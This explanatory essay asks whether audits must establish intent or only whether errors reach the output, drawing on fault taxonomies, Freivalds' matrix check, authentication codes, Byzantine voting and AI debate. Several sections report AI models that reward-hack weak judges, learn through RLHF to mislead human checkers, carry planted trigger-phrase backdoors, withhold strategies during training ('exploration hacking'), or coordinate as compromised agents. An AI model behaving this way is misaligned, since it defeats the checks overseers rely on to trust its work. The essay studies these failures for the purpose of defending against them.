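# Whether an audit must detect the intent behind errors or only whether errors reach the output

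## What an audit decides and what counts as intent

An audit is a check of a system's results or records by someone who does not assume they are correct. Accountants audit company books, election officials audit vote counts, and engineers audit computations by running them again on other machines. An auditor can stop after finding that a result is wrong, or go on to ask whether someone or something made it wrong on purpose. Fields differ on where to stop, partly because intent is usually harder to establish than an error, and partly because people use audits for different purposes.

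Suppose a company's quarterly report lists 4,632 units of a spare part when the warehouse holds 4,120. The numbers differ by 512, a single binary digit, so a failing processor could have caused the error by flipping that digit while adding up the stock records. This is plausible, since *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes fleeting computational errors in processors that manufacturing tests had not caught. A careless analyst could also have copied last quarter's figure into this quarter's column, or a saboteur could have entered the wrong number so that nobody would reorder the part and the factory would stop. Counting the parts in the warehouse would reveal the error whichever of the three caused it.

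### Three decisions

How much more the company needs to know depends on what it has to decide. The count is enough to accept or reject the output (the result that leaves the system and others rely on). In all three cases, the company would strike out 4,632 and print 4,120.

Whether to keep using the component is a separate decision. A component is any part whose work feeds the result, such as a processor, a program, a person or an AI model. The decision depends on how the component will behave in the future, and one wrong number is weak evidence of that. For hardware, a pattern of errors is often enough to decide, without considering intent. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which aims to give engineers a common vocabulary for computer faults and failures, notes that engineers need not isolate a part because of an intermittent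 fault, and that a recurring error is the sign that the fault is not intermittent. For people, intent matters, because a second reader will catch much of what a careless analyst gets wrong, but a saboteur who hears about the second reader will change method.

The company may also want to punish someone or redesign the process, and both decisions depend on the cause of the error. Even where nobody suspects malice, Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide whether a harmful mistake was professional malpractice. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, argue that more code review and testing may work reasonably well if most flaws are accidents. If the significant ones are malicious, they would rather hire more trustworthy programmers and put more effort into penetration testing, in which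 testers attack the system themselves. The harm from a false alarm, meaning an honest component or result that the audit flags as wrong or malicious, also depends on the decision, since a needless recount wastes an afternoon while an honest analyst who is wrongly dismissed loses a job.

### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the chip's case, the fault is a defect in one circuit. It lies dormant until a calculation uses that circuit. The fault then becomes active and produces an error, the sum of 4,632 in memory. There is no failure until the report goes out with that sum in it, so "errors reaching the output" means the same thing as "failure" in their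 terms.

Many errors never get that far, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the number of failures. Redundancy, such as a second calculation that disagrees, may stop an error, or the system may overwrite the bad value or never need it. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor, the kind of chip companies use to train large AI models. They compared the memory after each run with the memory after a fault-free run, and classed the defect as benign where the two matched. About 25,000 runs gave wrong results with no warning, and about 28,000 hung or raised an error signal. *TrainSDC* (2026) examines how such silent errors affect the training of language models. Some fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage, and a large immediate deviation is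 not necessarily the most harmful one.

The chain also repeats at every level. A failure of the processor is a fault in the reporting system around it. Someone auditing the processor would count the wrong sum as a failure, while for someone auditing the report it is still only an error. So an auditor has to decide which system's output is being audited before asking whether errors reach it.

### Objective and intent

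Nothing in the chain refers to a motive. Avižienis and colleagues introduce motives when they classify faults by origin, using eight viewpoints with two classes each. That would give 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Two of the viewpoints are easy to confuse. *Objective* is whether the person meant to cause harm, and *intent* is whether the person meant to do the thing that turned out to be a fault. For malicious faults, they drop the question of intent because a malicious objective already implies it. Faults without malice can be deliberate or nondeliberate. A typing slip is nondeliberate, but people also knowingly make bad decisions, usually to save money or to keep a system fast and easy to use.

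A fault can be deliberate without being malicious. In an example from Landwehr and colleagues, a programmer adds a feature so that maintainers can debug a system remotely, without meaning to let intruders in, but any intruder who finds the feature can use it as a trapdoor. Of the 50 flaws that Landwehr and colleagues documented, they classed 32 as inadvertent, 10 as malicious and 8 as intentional without malice, though they caution that the collection is not a representative sample. In the warehouse, the equivalent is an analyst who knowingly skips the reconciliation step to meet a deadline. An investigator who asks only whether the analyst acted deliberately will learn that they did, and may wrongly infer malice.

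For an audit, the useful sense of intent is what someone or something acts to achieve, as distinct from the act's effect. This is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call "objective" than to what they call "intent".

### Corrupted and malicious components

Under this definition of intent, a corrupted component, such as the chip, gives wrong results because of wear, bugs, bad data or tampering, with no aim of its own. A malicious component, such as the saboteur, gives wrong results in pursuit of an aim. The careless analyst has aims, but the wrong number serves none of them, so for an audit the analyst counts as corrupted.

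This distinction is hard to apply to a planted backdoor. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, describes the hardware version, a chip that maliciously departs from its specification either after a fixed number of uses (a "time bomb") or on one particular input (a "cheat code"). An attacker can do something similar to an AI model by training it on examples that pair a rare phrase with a wrong answer, so that it behaves normally until the phrase appears. The model need not have any goal of its own. Landwehr and colleagues met the same difficulty with ordinary programs and, "not wishing to endow programs with intentions", used "malicious code" as shorthand for code introduced by a person with malicious intent. By that reasoning, the backdoored model is a corrupted component and the malice belongs to the attacker. An auditor who examined the model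 for motives could correctly find none and then wrongly pass it as safe.

The other hard case involves no attacker. Developers train many AI models by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If an imperfect check does the scoring, a wrong answer that the check misses gets the same score as a right one. On a task that the model cannot yet solve, these missed wrong answers are the only ones rewarded, so every adjustment favours them. This can happen even if the developers want only right answers and the model has no aims. Whether training can give a model something that deserves to be called an aim is a separate and harder question. Experiments would have to show how strong this effect of training is in practice.

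### Selected errors

The saboteur, the backdoored model and the badly trained model all make errors that were selected *because* the check will miss them. The component itself may select them, or whoever tampered with it, or a training process.

Suppose the auditor checks the stock figure by comparing only the last two digits of the reported total with those of the true count. A reported total of 4,632 fails because the true count ends in 20. If every wrong total were equally likely, the check would miss about 1 per cent of them. But a saboteur who knows the rule can report 4,620 instead, and the same check will miss the error every time.

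If the auditor instead draws two of the four digit positions at random after the report is final, the check is about as good against haphazard errors as before. Any wrong four-digit total differs from the true one in at least one position, and at most three of the six possible pairs of positions miss every difference. A wrong total therefore escapes detection at most half the time, however carefully someone chose it. This worst-case guarantee is weak, but it bounds undetected error for every possible pattern of errors, including selected ones.

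Cryptographers draw the same distinction between two kinds of check on stored or transmitted data. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a checksum is designed to detect only accidental changes, while a message authentication code is designed to detect intentional, unauthorised changes as well. Anyone who knows a checksum's rule can alter the data and compute a matching checksum, but computing a matching authentication code requires a secret key that the intruder lacks. The code can therefore expose a deliberate change, but it doesn't show who made the change, why, or whether it was deliberate.

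An error can pass a check without having been selected to do so. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, only 1.01 per cent of the corrupted values were infinities or the special code for "not a number", which software screens often look for. About half were zeros, and the remaining 48 per cent were ordinary-looking numbers. Errors from a defective chip, with no attacker behind it, would therefore have passed such a screen almost every time. The test for selection is whether a different check would have led to different errors, as it would with a saboteur but not with a defective chip.

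| Component | Aim behind the errors | Selected errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing chip | None | No |
| Careless analyst | None | No |
| Saboteur who knows the check | The saboteur's own | Yes |
| AI model with a planted backdoor | The attacker's | Yes, if the attacker chose the trigger to escape testing |
| AI model trained against a leaky check | None needed | Yes |

Malice without selection is possible too, since a saboteur in a hurry may just type in nonsense.

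### The claim and its premises

The claim to be tested is that an audit need only establish whether errors reach the output. Martin (2014), writing at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, comes close to this claim in *Non-Malicious Taint*. He discusses software that the military buys and writes of the source of a risk to the mission, "It does not matter if a malicious saboteur is the cause." He defines taint as a state of the product, so it does not depend on anyone's intent. Yet he also stresses that attackers, unlike storms and corrosion, study their targets and can change their methods within hours or days. The two points are compatible only if whoever designs the check assumes that somebody will look for its gaps.

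The claim needs three premises:

1. The auditor can judge the output without knowing what caused it.
2. All the harm passes through the output.
3. The only decision to be made is about this output.

For the stock figure, the auditor can judge the output because the shelves are an independent record, meaning evidence of the right answer that the audited component could not alter. If the auditor had only a database that the staff can edit, comparing the report with it would still catch a chip that miscalculated the total, but not a saboteur who changed both. What the auditor may conclude from a match would then depend on whether the concern is a fault or sabotage. A mathematical proof can remove that dependence. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay on proving that programs meet a written specification, argues that such proofs spare the defender from listing possible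 attacks, provided that the specification rules out the bad behaviour. This is a significant condition, because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a system can comply with its specification and still fail its users, and people may dispute whether a failure has occurred at all.

The premise about harm is easier to refute. Avižienis and colleagues list access to confidential information among the goals of malicious faults, and such access can leave every output correct. A saboteur who correctly reports a stock of 4,120 each quarter but copies the customer list passes any audit of the stock figure. Martin's eight kinds of consequences of software weaknesses include reading data and hiding activities. He can count such harm without considering the saboteur's motive because he looks at the state of the whole product and its effect on the mission, rather than at a single output.

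As for the remaining premise, companies seldom buy a processor or hire an analyst for a single number. A good record is decent evidence about a chip that wears out gradually, but it is no evidence about a chip rigged to fail on its thousandth use, because the first 999 results are all correct. If an auditor checks every output, with a worst-case guarantee each time, the company can keep using a component it does not trust. Where that costs too much and the auditor relies on samples or past performance instead, the company is relying on a prediction about the component, and that prediction depends on whether anything is selecting the errors.

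## Computed answers: checks that hold whatever caused the error

Some computed answers are so much easier to check than to produce that an auditor can check every one, without having to predict how the component will behave. The standard example is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns, a computer finds each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. That takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or a billion in total when n is 1,000. Other methods need fewer multiplications, but the fastest one known in 1977 still took time proportional to about n^2.81. That year, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product in time proportional to n², according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016),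 which also gives the figure for the fastest method.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose someone claims that the n-by-n matrix C is the product of A and B. The auditor tosses a coin n times to get a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. The auditor also multiplies C by r, and accepts the claimed product if A(Br) equals Cr. Each of the three steps takes n² multiplications, so when n is 1,000 the auditor does three million of them instead of the billion needed to recompute the product by the standard method. In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes.

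If C is wrong, the error matrix D = C − AB has at least one nonzero column. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) points out that multiplying a matrix by r adds up the columns that r marks with a one, so the wrong product passes only if the marked columns of D add up to zero. All the possible lists can be sorted into pairs that differ only in whether they mark one particular nonzero column. The two sums in a pair differ by that column, so they cannot both be zero. At most one list in each pair therefore lets the error through, and the coin makes all lists equally likely, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If the auditor repeats the check with fresh tosses, a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

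The proof assumes nothing about D except that it isn't zero, so the bound is the same whether the error comes from a defective circuit or from a saboteur who has read the proof. The proof also requires r to be random and unknown to anyone who could still change C.

A small example shows why. Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], with each row in its own brackets. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Adding the error matrix [[1, −1], [0, 0]] gives a claimed product of [[20, 21], [43, 50]]. There are four possible lists:

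| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Auditor catches it |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Auditor catches it |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Error passes |

An auditor who draws r at random catches this error half the time in each round, but one who always uses (1, 1) never catches it, because the two wrong entries cancel. If accidental errors rarely cancel like this, the fixed list may be good enough against them. A saboteur who knows the list, however, can add a thousand to one entry and subtract a thousand from its neighbour. Publishing twenty different lists in advance would not help with a large matrix either, because twenty equations cannot determine a row of a thousand numbers, so some error will pass all twenty checks. Election auditors choose ballots at random for a similar reason.

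*Maverick* (2026) applies the check to a language model whose arithmetic runs on a machine that the user does not trust. It uses numbers from a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements, and the auditor draws each entry of r from the whole field instead of tossing a coin. As before, at most one value of an entry lets a given error through, so in a field with a billion elements, the chance that a single round misses an error is at most one in a billion. When the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, however, checking the answer takes about as long as recomputing it.

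Ordinary computers also round their numbers, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, draw r from a bell curve and prove that in exact arithmetic a wrong product then passes with probability zero. With rounding, the probability depends on how large the error is compared with the tolerance. A saboteur could still hide errors about as small as the rounding errors, and whether those matter depends on what the company does with the product. No version of the check covers the inputs, so if someone put false stock records into A, a correctly computed product will still pass.

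### Predictable checks and accidents

Freivalds' check with r fixed at (1, 1) compares row totals, so it is a checksum. Engineers use checksums because they take little computation and can help to correct an error as well as find it. In the Huang-Abraham scheme, which Ji and colleagues describe, the computer carries row and column totals through the multiplication. If one entry is wrong, one row total and one column total don't match, and the wrong entry is where that row and column cross. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* gives another method without randomness, which corrects a product in time proportional to n² if at most one entry is wrong. That condition is an assumption about the cause of the error, reasonable for an isolated memory fault but not for a saboteur, who will change as many entries as necessary.

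Even accidents can break the assumption. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the true product is [[5, 6], [7, 6]] and a fault swaps its columns, giving [[6, 5], [6, 7]]. The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both columns still add up to 12, so the totals don't reveal the swap. Swapped rows and columns are a common memory fault, usually caused by the hardware looking up the wrong address. An auditor who relies on fixed totals therefore has to know which accidents are likely. Drawing r at random lets an auditor catch the swap half the time in each round without knowing anything about memory faults.

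The secret key in a message authentication code serves the same purpose as the random list r in Freivalds' check. Suppose the warehouse sends its count of 4,120 to head office, and both hold two secret numbers, a and b, chosen at random between 0 and 10,006 and used only once. The warehouse attaches a tag, the remainder when a × 4,120 + b is divided by the prime number 10,007. To replace the count with 4,632 undetected, an intruder must work out how much a × 512 changes the tag. The original count and tag are consistent with every possible value of a, so the intruder can only guess, with a 1 in 10,007 chance of being right. The same odds apply to any other four-digit figure. If a and b leak, the tag becomes an ordinary checksum. An analyst who legitimately holds them can also attach a valid tag to a false count, because the code protects the message only from changes made after it is written.

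### Errors selected by training

A saboteur has to know the fixed list to exploit it, but training can lead a model to exploit gaps in a check that nobody knows about. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides evidence for this. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model to raise its predicted ratings.

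Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the programs, the training reward was based on whether the program passed the two simplest available tests, rather than on a predicted rating, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. After training, thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

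Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. For the questions, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, a sign that the check used in training affects which errors remain.

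They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3 per cent (guessing would score 50 per cent) at detecting flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Their probe did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. A method that catches planted deception can therefore miss errors that a comparison with the right answers would reveal.

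Later work casts doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be explained by major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum post of the same title, they say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. A buggy reward is a fallible check, so the experiment may still illustrate selection, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training produces it.

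*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence, though about misleading language rather than wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

The clearest result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results of this training. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct, and the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge accepted some wrong answers, and training made those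 answers more common, although the researchers wanted only correct ones.

Random mistakes by the judge do much less harm. Gupta (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, finds that random errors mostly slow a model's learning, though they can also lower its final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make its performance collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by adding simple trigger patterns that caused systematic mistakes in an otherwise perfect checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training could not by itself explain what happened to the model. Measuring a checker's error rate on ordinary answers may therefore reveal little about how it will perform once a model has trained against it.

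Selection can also remove correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge systematically underrated one kind of correct answer, which trained the model to withhold such answers even though it had the knowledge to give them. Combining several judges did not help when they shared this bias.

### Answers too hard to check directly

Freivalds' check is a simple case of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited time tests a claim by a more powerful prover. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents it this way, with a prover who claims that C is the product and a verifier who tests the claim using a single random number and its powers. An interactive proof should be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except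 with a small, known probability. Soundness applies even to a prover that knows the whole protocol and is trying to deceive, so the verifier does not need to investigate the prover's motives.

But the claim must have a precise mathematical form, and many questions people want AI systems to answer don't have one. AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to get something like soundness when a person makes the final check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, repeatedly narrowing the dispute to a point small enough for a person to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the change, and the other objects that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function, relying on a library's documentation, and the second replies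 that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed. If the objection is right, it doesn't matter whether the first system introduced the bug by mistake or on purpose.

This works only if an honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes found in 2020, in experiments with human debaters, that arguments could contain a flaw that nobody could locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this obfuscated-arguments problem with an example about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose that Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. One or two of these claims are false. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so he knows that there is a flaw. But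 to point to a false claim, he would have to find a factor, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right, and lose.

Knowing Alice's intent would not help Bob find the factor. She may not know where it is either, so even a full account of what she knows would not reveal which claim is false.

An earlier response to the problem made debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the advantage of narrowing the dispute. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice still breaks her argument into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error. Suppose that one of ten subclaims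 is false and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01, and she gains almost nothing.

The proof limits the average payoff of any prover in a given class, whatever its aim. Against a suitable Bob, Alice's average payoff can't exceed a known maximum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can reach that maximum. Whoever runs the training can therefore use her average payoff to tell whether she is mostly answering correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few.

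A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with ρ, the most that the argument can multiply a doubt. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs every one of 100 steps to be right, ρ is 100, since a 1 per cent doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false answers through. Stability also affects how much work Bob must do. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, the known maximum is only 1/4,096. The margin has to be smaller still, and Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the margin, so achieving the bound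 may take a lot of work in practice.

An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. The protocol also has a gap that the proof does not address. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, which a judge who sees only one branch of the argument would not notice.

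Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in the mathematics experiment. They trained the model to play a critic as well as a solver, and the judge read the critic's objections before deciding. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The benefit depended on limiting each objection to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the model had learned to exploit a different weakness in the same judge. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens unless developers restrict the players.

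They also ran versions with misaligned instructions in the model's prompt. Training still improved the model's accuracy, and debate improved it more than the judge alone did. The rewards evidently had more effect than the aim in the prompt. This is encouraging for audits that ignore intent, although an aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to override than a few lines of text.

### When no single error is catastrophic

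The guarantee in prover-estimator debate is weaker than Freivalds' in one important respect, because it is an average over many questions, while Freivalds' bound applies to each product separately. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time satisfies an average whether its mistakes are scattered or all concern the same critical decision, so anything that selects the errors can put them where they do the most damage.

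Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, describes conditions under which an average is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that developers have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Let h be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep the total extra loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what its developers want, to roughly h × k × √T. The average extra loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, and after 10,000 decisions it is about a hundredth of h × k. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also needs an accurate measure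 of the loss from each decision, because retraining cannot remove errors that the measure misses.

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply this idea in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers have trained the agent through debate and keep retraining it on its work. A separate model, trained to check papers, debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

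The argument has four steps: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means almost always answering correctly, retraining keeps the error rate low during use, and an agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable damage. For the last step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a competent adversary could make it, without trying to distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage. They assume this because they can't tell where the judging fails. They then ask whether the agent can make enough errors in one run to sabotage the research.

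The cause still matters in one way, because it affects whether errors occur together. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is an error on average, and sabotage requires 20 errors in the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that makes no errors in 19 runs and 20 in the next has the same average, and its sabotage succeeds once in 20 runs. The limit therefore has to apply to every run, not to the average across runs. The developers also have to prevent the agent from coordinating across runs, which is one purpose of resetting the data centre.

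Intent also matters in the first step. A model might avoid certain successful strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it would prefer people not to know about. A developer would see training level off and wrongly conclude that the model was playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues would ask only for evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, so that nobody has to define or detect a hidden aim. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that that debater was not exploration hacking. But they do not yet know how to get such evidence reliably, and they conclude that the safety case as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

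*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the method itself, arguing that safety cases for AI alignment depart from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while the AI versions mostly justify a finished system. Christiano sees a different danger: low-stakes decisions can add up. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, thousands of small changes can make things worse without any one of them looking serious enough to stop.

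If a single error is enough to cause a catastrophe, retraining the model afterwards is too late, and a low average error rate does not rule that error out. The developer then needs reason to expect that the model will behave as well when an error would be catastrophic as it did in training, even if it can tell when someone is testing it.

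## Computers and AI agents that vote on an answer

When nobody can check an answer directly, a designer can have several computers compute it and use the answer that most of them give. If two computers total the stock at 4,120 and a third at 4,632, the company prints 4,120 without finding out what went wrong with the third. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that this kind of voting was the only way they knew to build a reliable computer system, apart from using more reliable parts.

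"The Byzantine Generals Problem" introduced the Byzantine fault model, in which a faulty machine may do anything, including stopping, sending wrong numbers, or sending different numbers to different machines. The name comes from a story about generals besieging a city who have to agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. A protocol that tolerates f such faults has a worst-case guarantee, which holds for any f or fewer faulty components, even if they coordinate, as AI agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

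### Why three machines are not enough

Suppose a scanner counts a company's spare parts and sends two computers, A and B, an instruction to reorder or not. Any one of the three machines may be faulty. The company requires that if both computers work, they act on the same instruction, and that if the scanner works, every working computer follow the instruction it sent.

Computer A receives "reorder" from the scanner and checks with B, which reports that the scanner sent "don't reorder". Either B is faulty and has misreported the instruction, or the scanner is faulty and sent two different ones. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. If B is faulty, the second requirement obliges A to reorder, so A must always follow the scanner. By the same reasoning, B must always follow the scanner. When the scanner is faulty, A therefore reorders and B doesn't,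 which breaks the first requirement. A more elaborate exchange of messages would not avoid this, although Lamport and colleagues warn against relying on informal arguments like this one and refer readers to a rigorous proof.

A third computer, C, solves the problem. Each computer sends the other two the value it received from the scanner, then acts on the majority of its three values. If C is faulty, A still has the correct value from the scanner and a correct copy from B, which outvote whatever C sends. If the scanner is faulty, all three computers work and pass on what they received accurately, so they end up with the same three values and make the same decision.

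Tolerating f faults takes 3f + 1 machines. If six machines could tolerate two faults, three machines could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, but three machines cannot tolerate one fault. The number of messages also grows quickly. In the basic protocol, the last round alone can take 120 messages with seven machines and 3,024 with ten, though the machines can combine some of them.

A machine can send conflicting messages without malice. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty device that puts a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. They also point out that the protocol only makes the processors use the same input. If the scanner miscounts and sends every computer the same wrong figure, the computers will agree on it.

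### The price of not asking about intent

A system needs fewer machines if they can fail only by stopping than if they can also give wrong answers. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a 2026 design for AI agents that vote, cites two widely used protocols, Paxos and Raft, which need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that stop. These protocols record each decision on at least f + 1 machines. Any two groups of f + 1 share a machine, so a later group always includes one that holds the earlier decision. If that machine might give a false record, the groups must overlap more. With 3f + 1 machines and groups of 2f + 1, any two groups share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one shared machine works properly even if f are faulty.

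The extra f machines let the system tolerate faults without determining intent. It needs four machines instead of three to tolerate one fault, or ten instead of seven to tolerate three. The company cannot drop the extra machines merely by establishing that nobody is malicious, because the protocols that need fewer machines depend on no machine ever giving a wrong answer, and a worn chip can cause one as easily as a saboteur can.

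*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a language model's mistakes as if the model had stopped, on the grounds that they are "incorrect but not adversarial", and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. That number can be right, but for a different reason. If reliable software gives every agent the same question and counts the votes, f + 1 correct answers will outvote f wrong ones, even if the wrong ones are malicious. The result depends on whether the company can trust the software that counts the votes and whether at most f agents are wrong.

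Signatures are another way to manage with one fewer machine. If the scanner signs its instructions and nobody can forge the signature, computers A and B can show each other the signed messages. Two conflicting instructions with valid signatures prove that the scanner is faulty, and both computers can then follow a default rule, so three machines are enough.

As with checksums and authentication codes, however, the designer has to consider intent when choosing the signature. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and using the remainder after division by a power of two. With 5,001 as the secret number and 16,384 as the divisor, the signature for message 3 is 15,003. A broken processor has a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing it by accident. A person who sees the message and the signature can divide one by the other to recover the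 secret number, then sign anything. Lamport and colleagues say that signing becomes a cryptography problem if a "malicious intelligence" may be guiding the faulty machine.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The guarantee does not cover cases in which more than f machines fail. Suppose that each of three computers gets 1 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about 0.03 per cent of questions. If they always go wrong on the same questions, the vote will be wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single computer.

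An attack can make machines fail together. A saboteur who finds a flaw in one copy of a program can exploit it in every identical copy, so the number of faulty machines may go from none to all at once. Attacks can also spread between AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can compromise a whole network of others that trust it.

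One response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Chen and Avižienis, who adapted it from duplicating hardware. Its benefit depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

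Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure.

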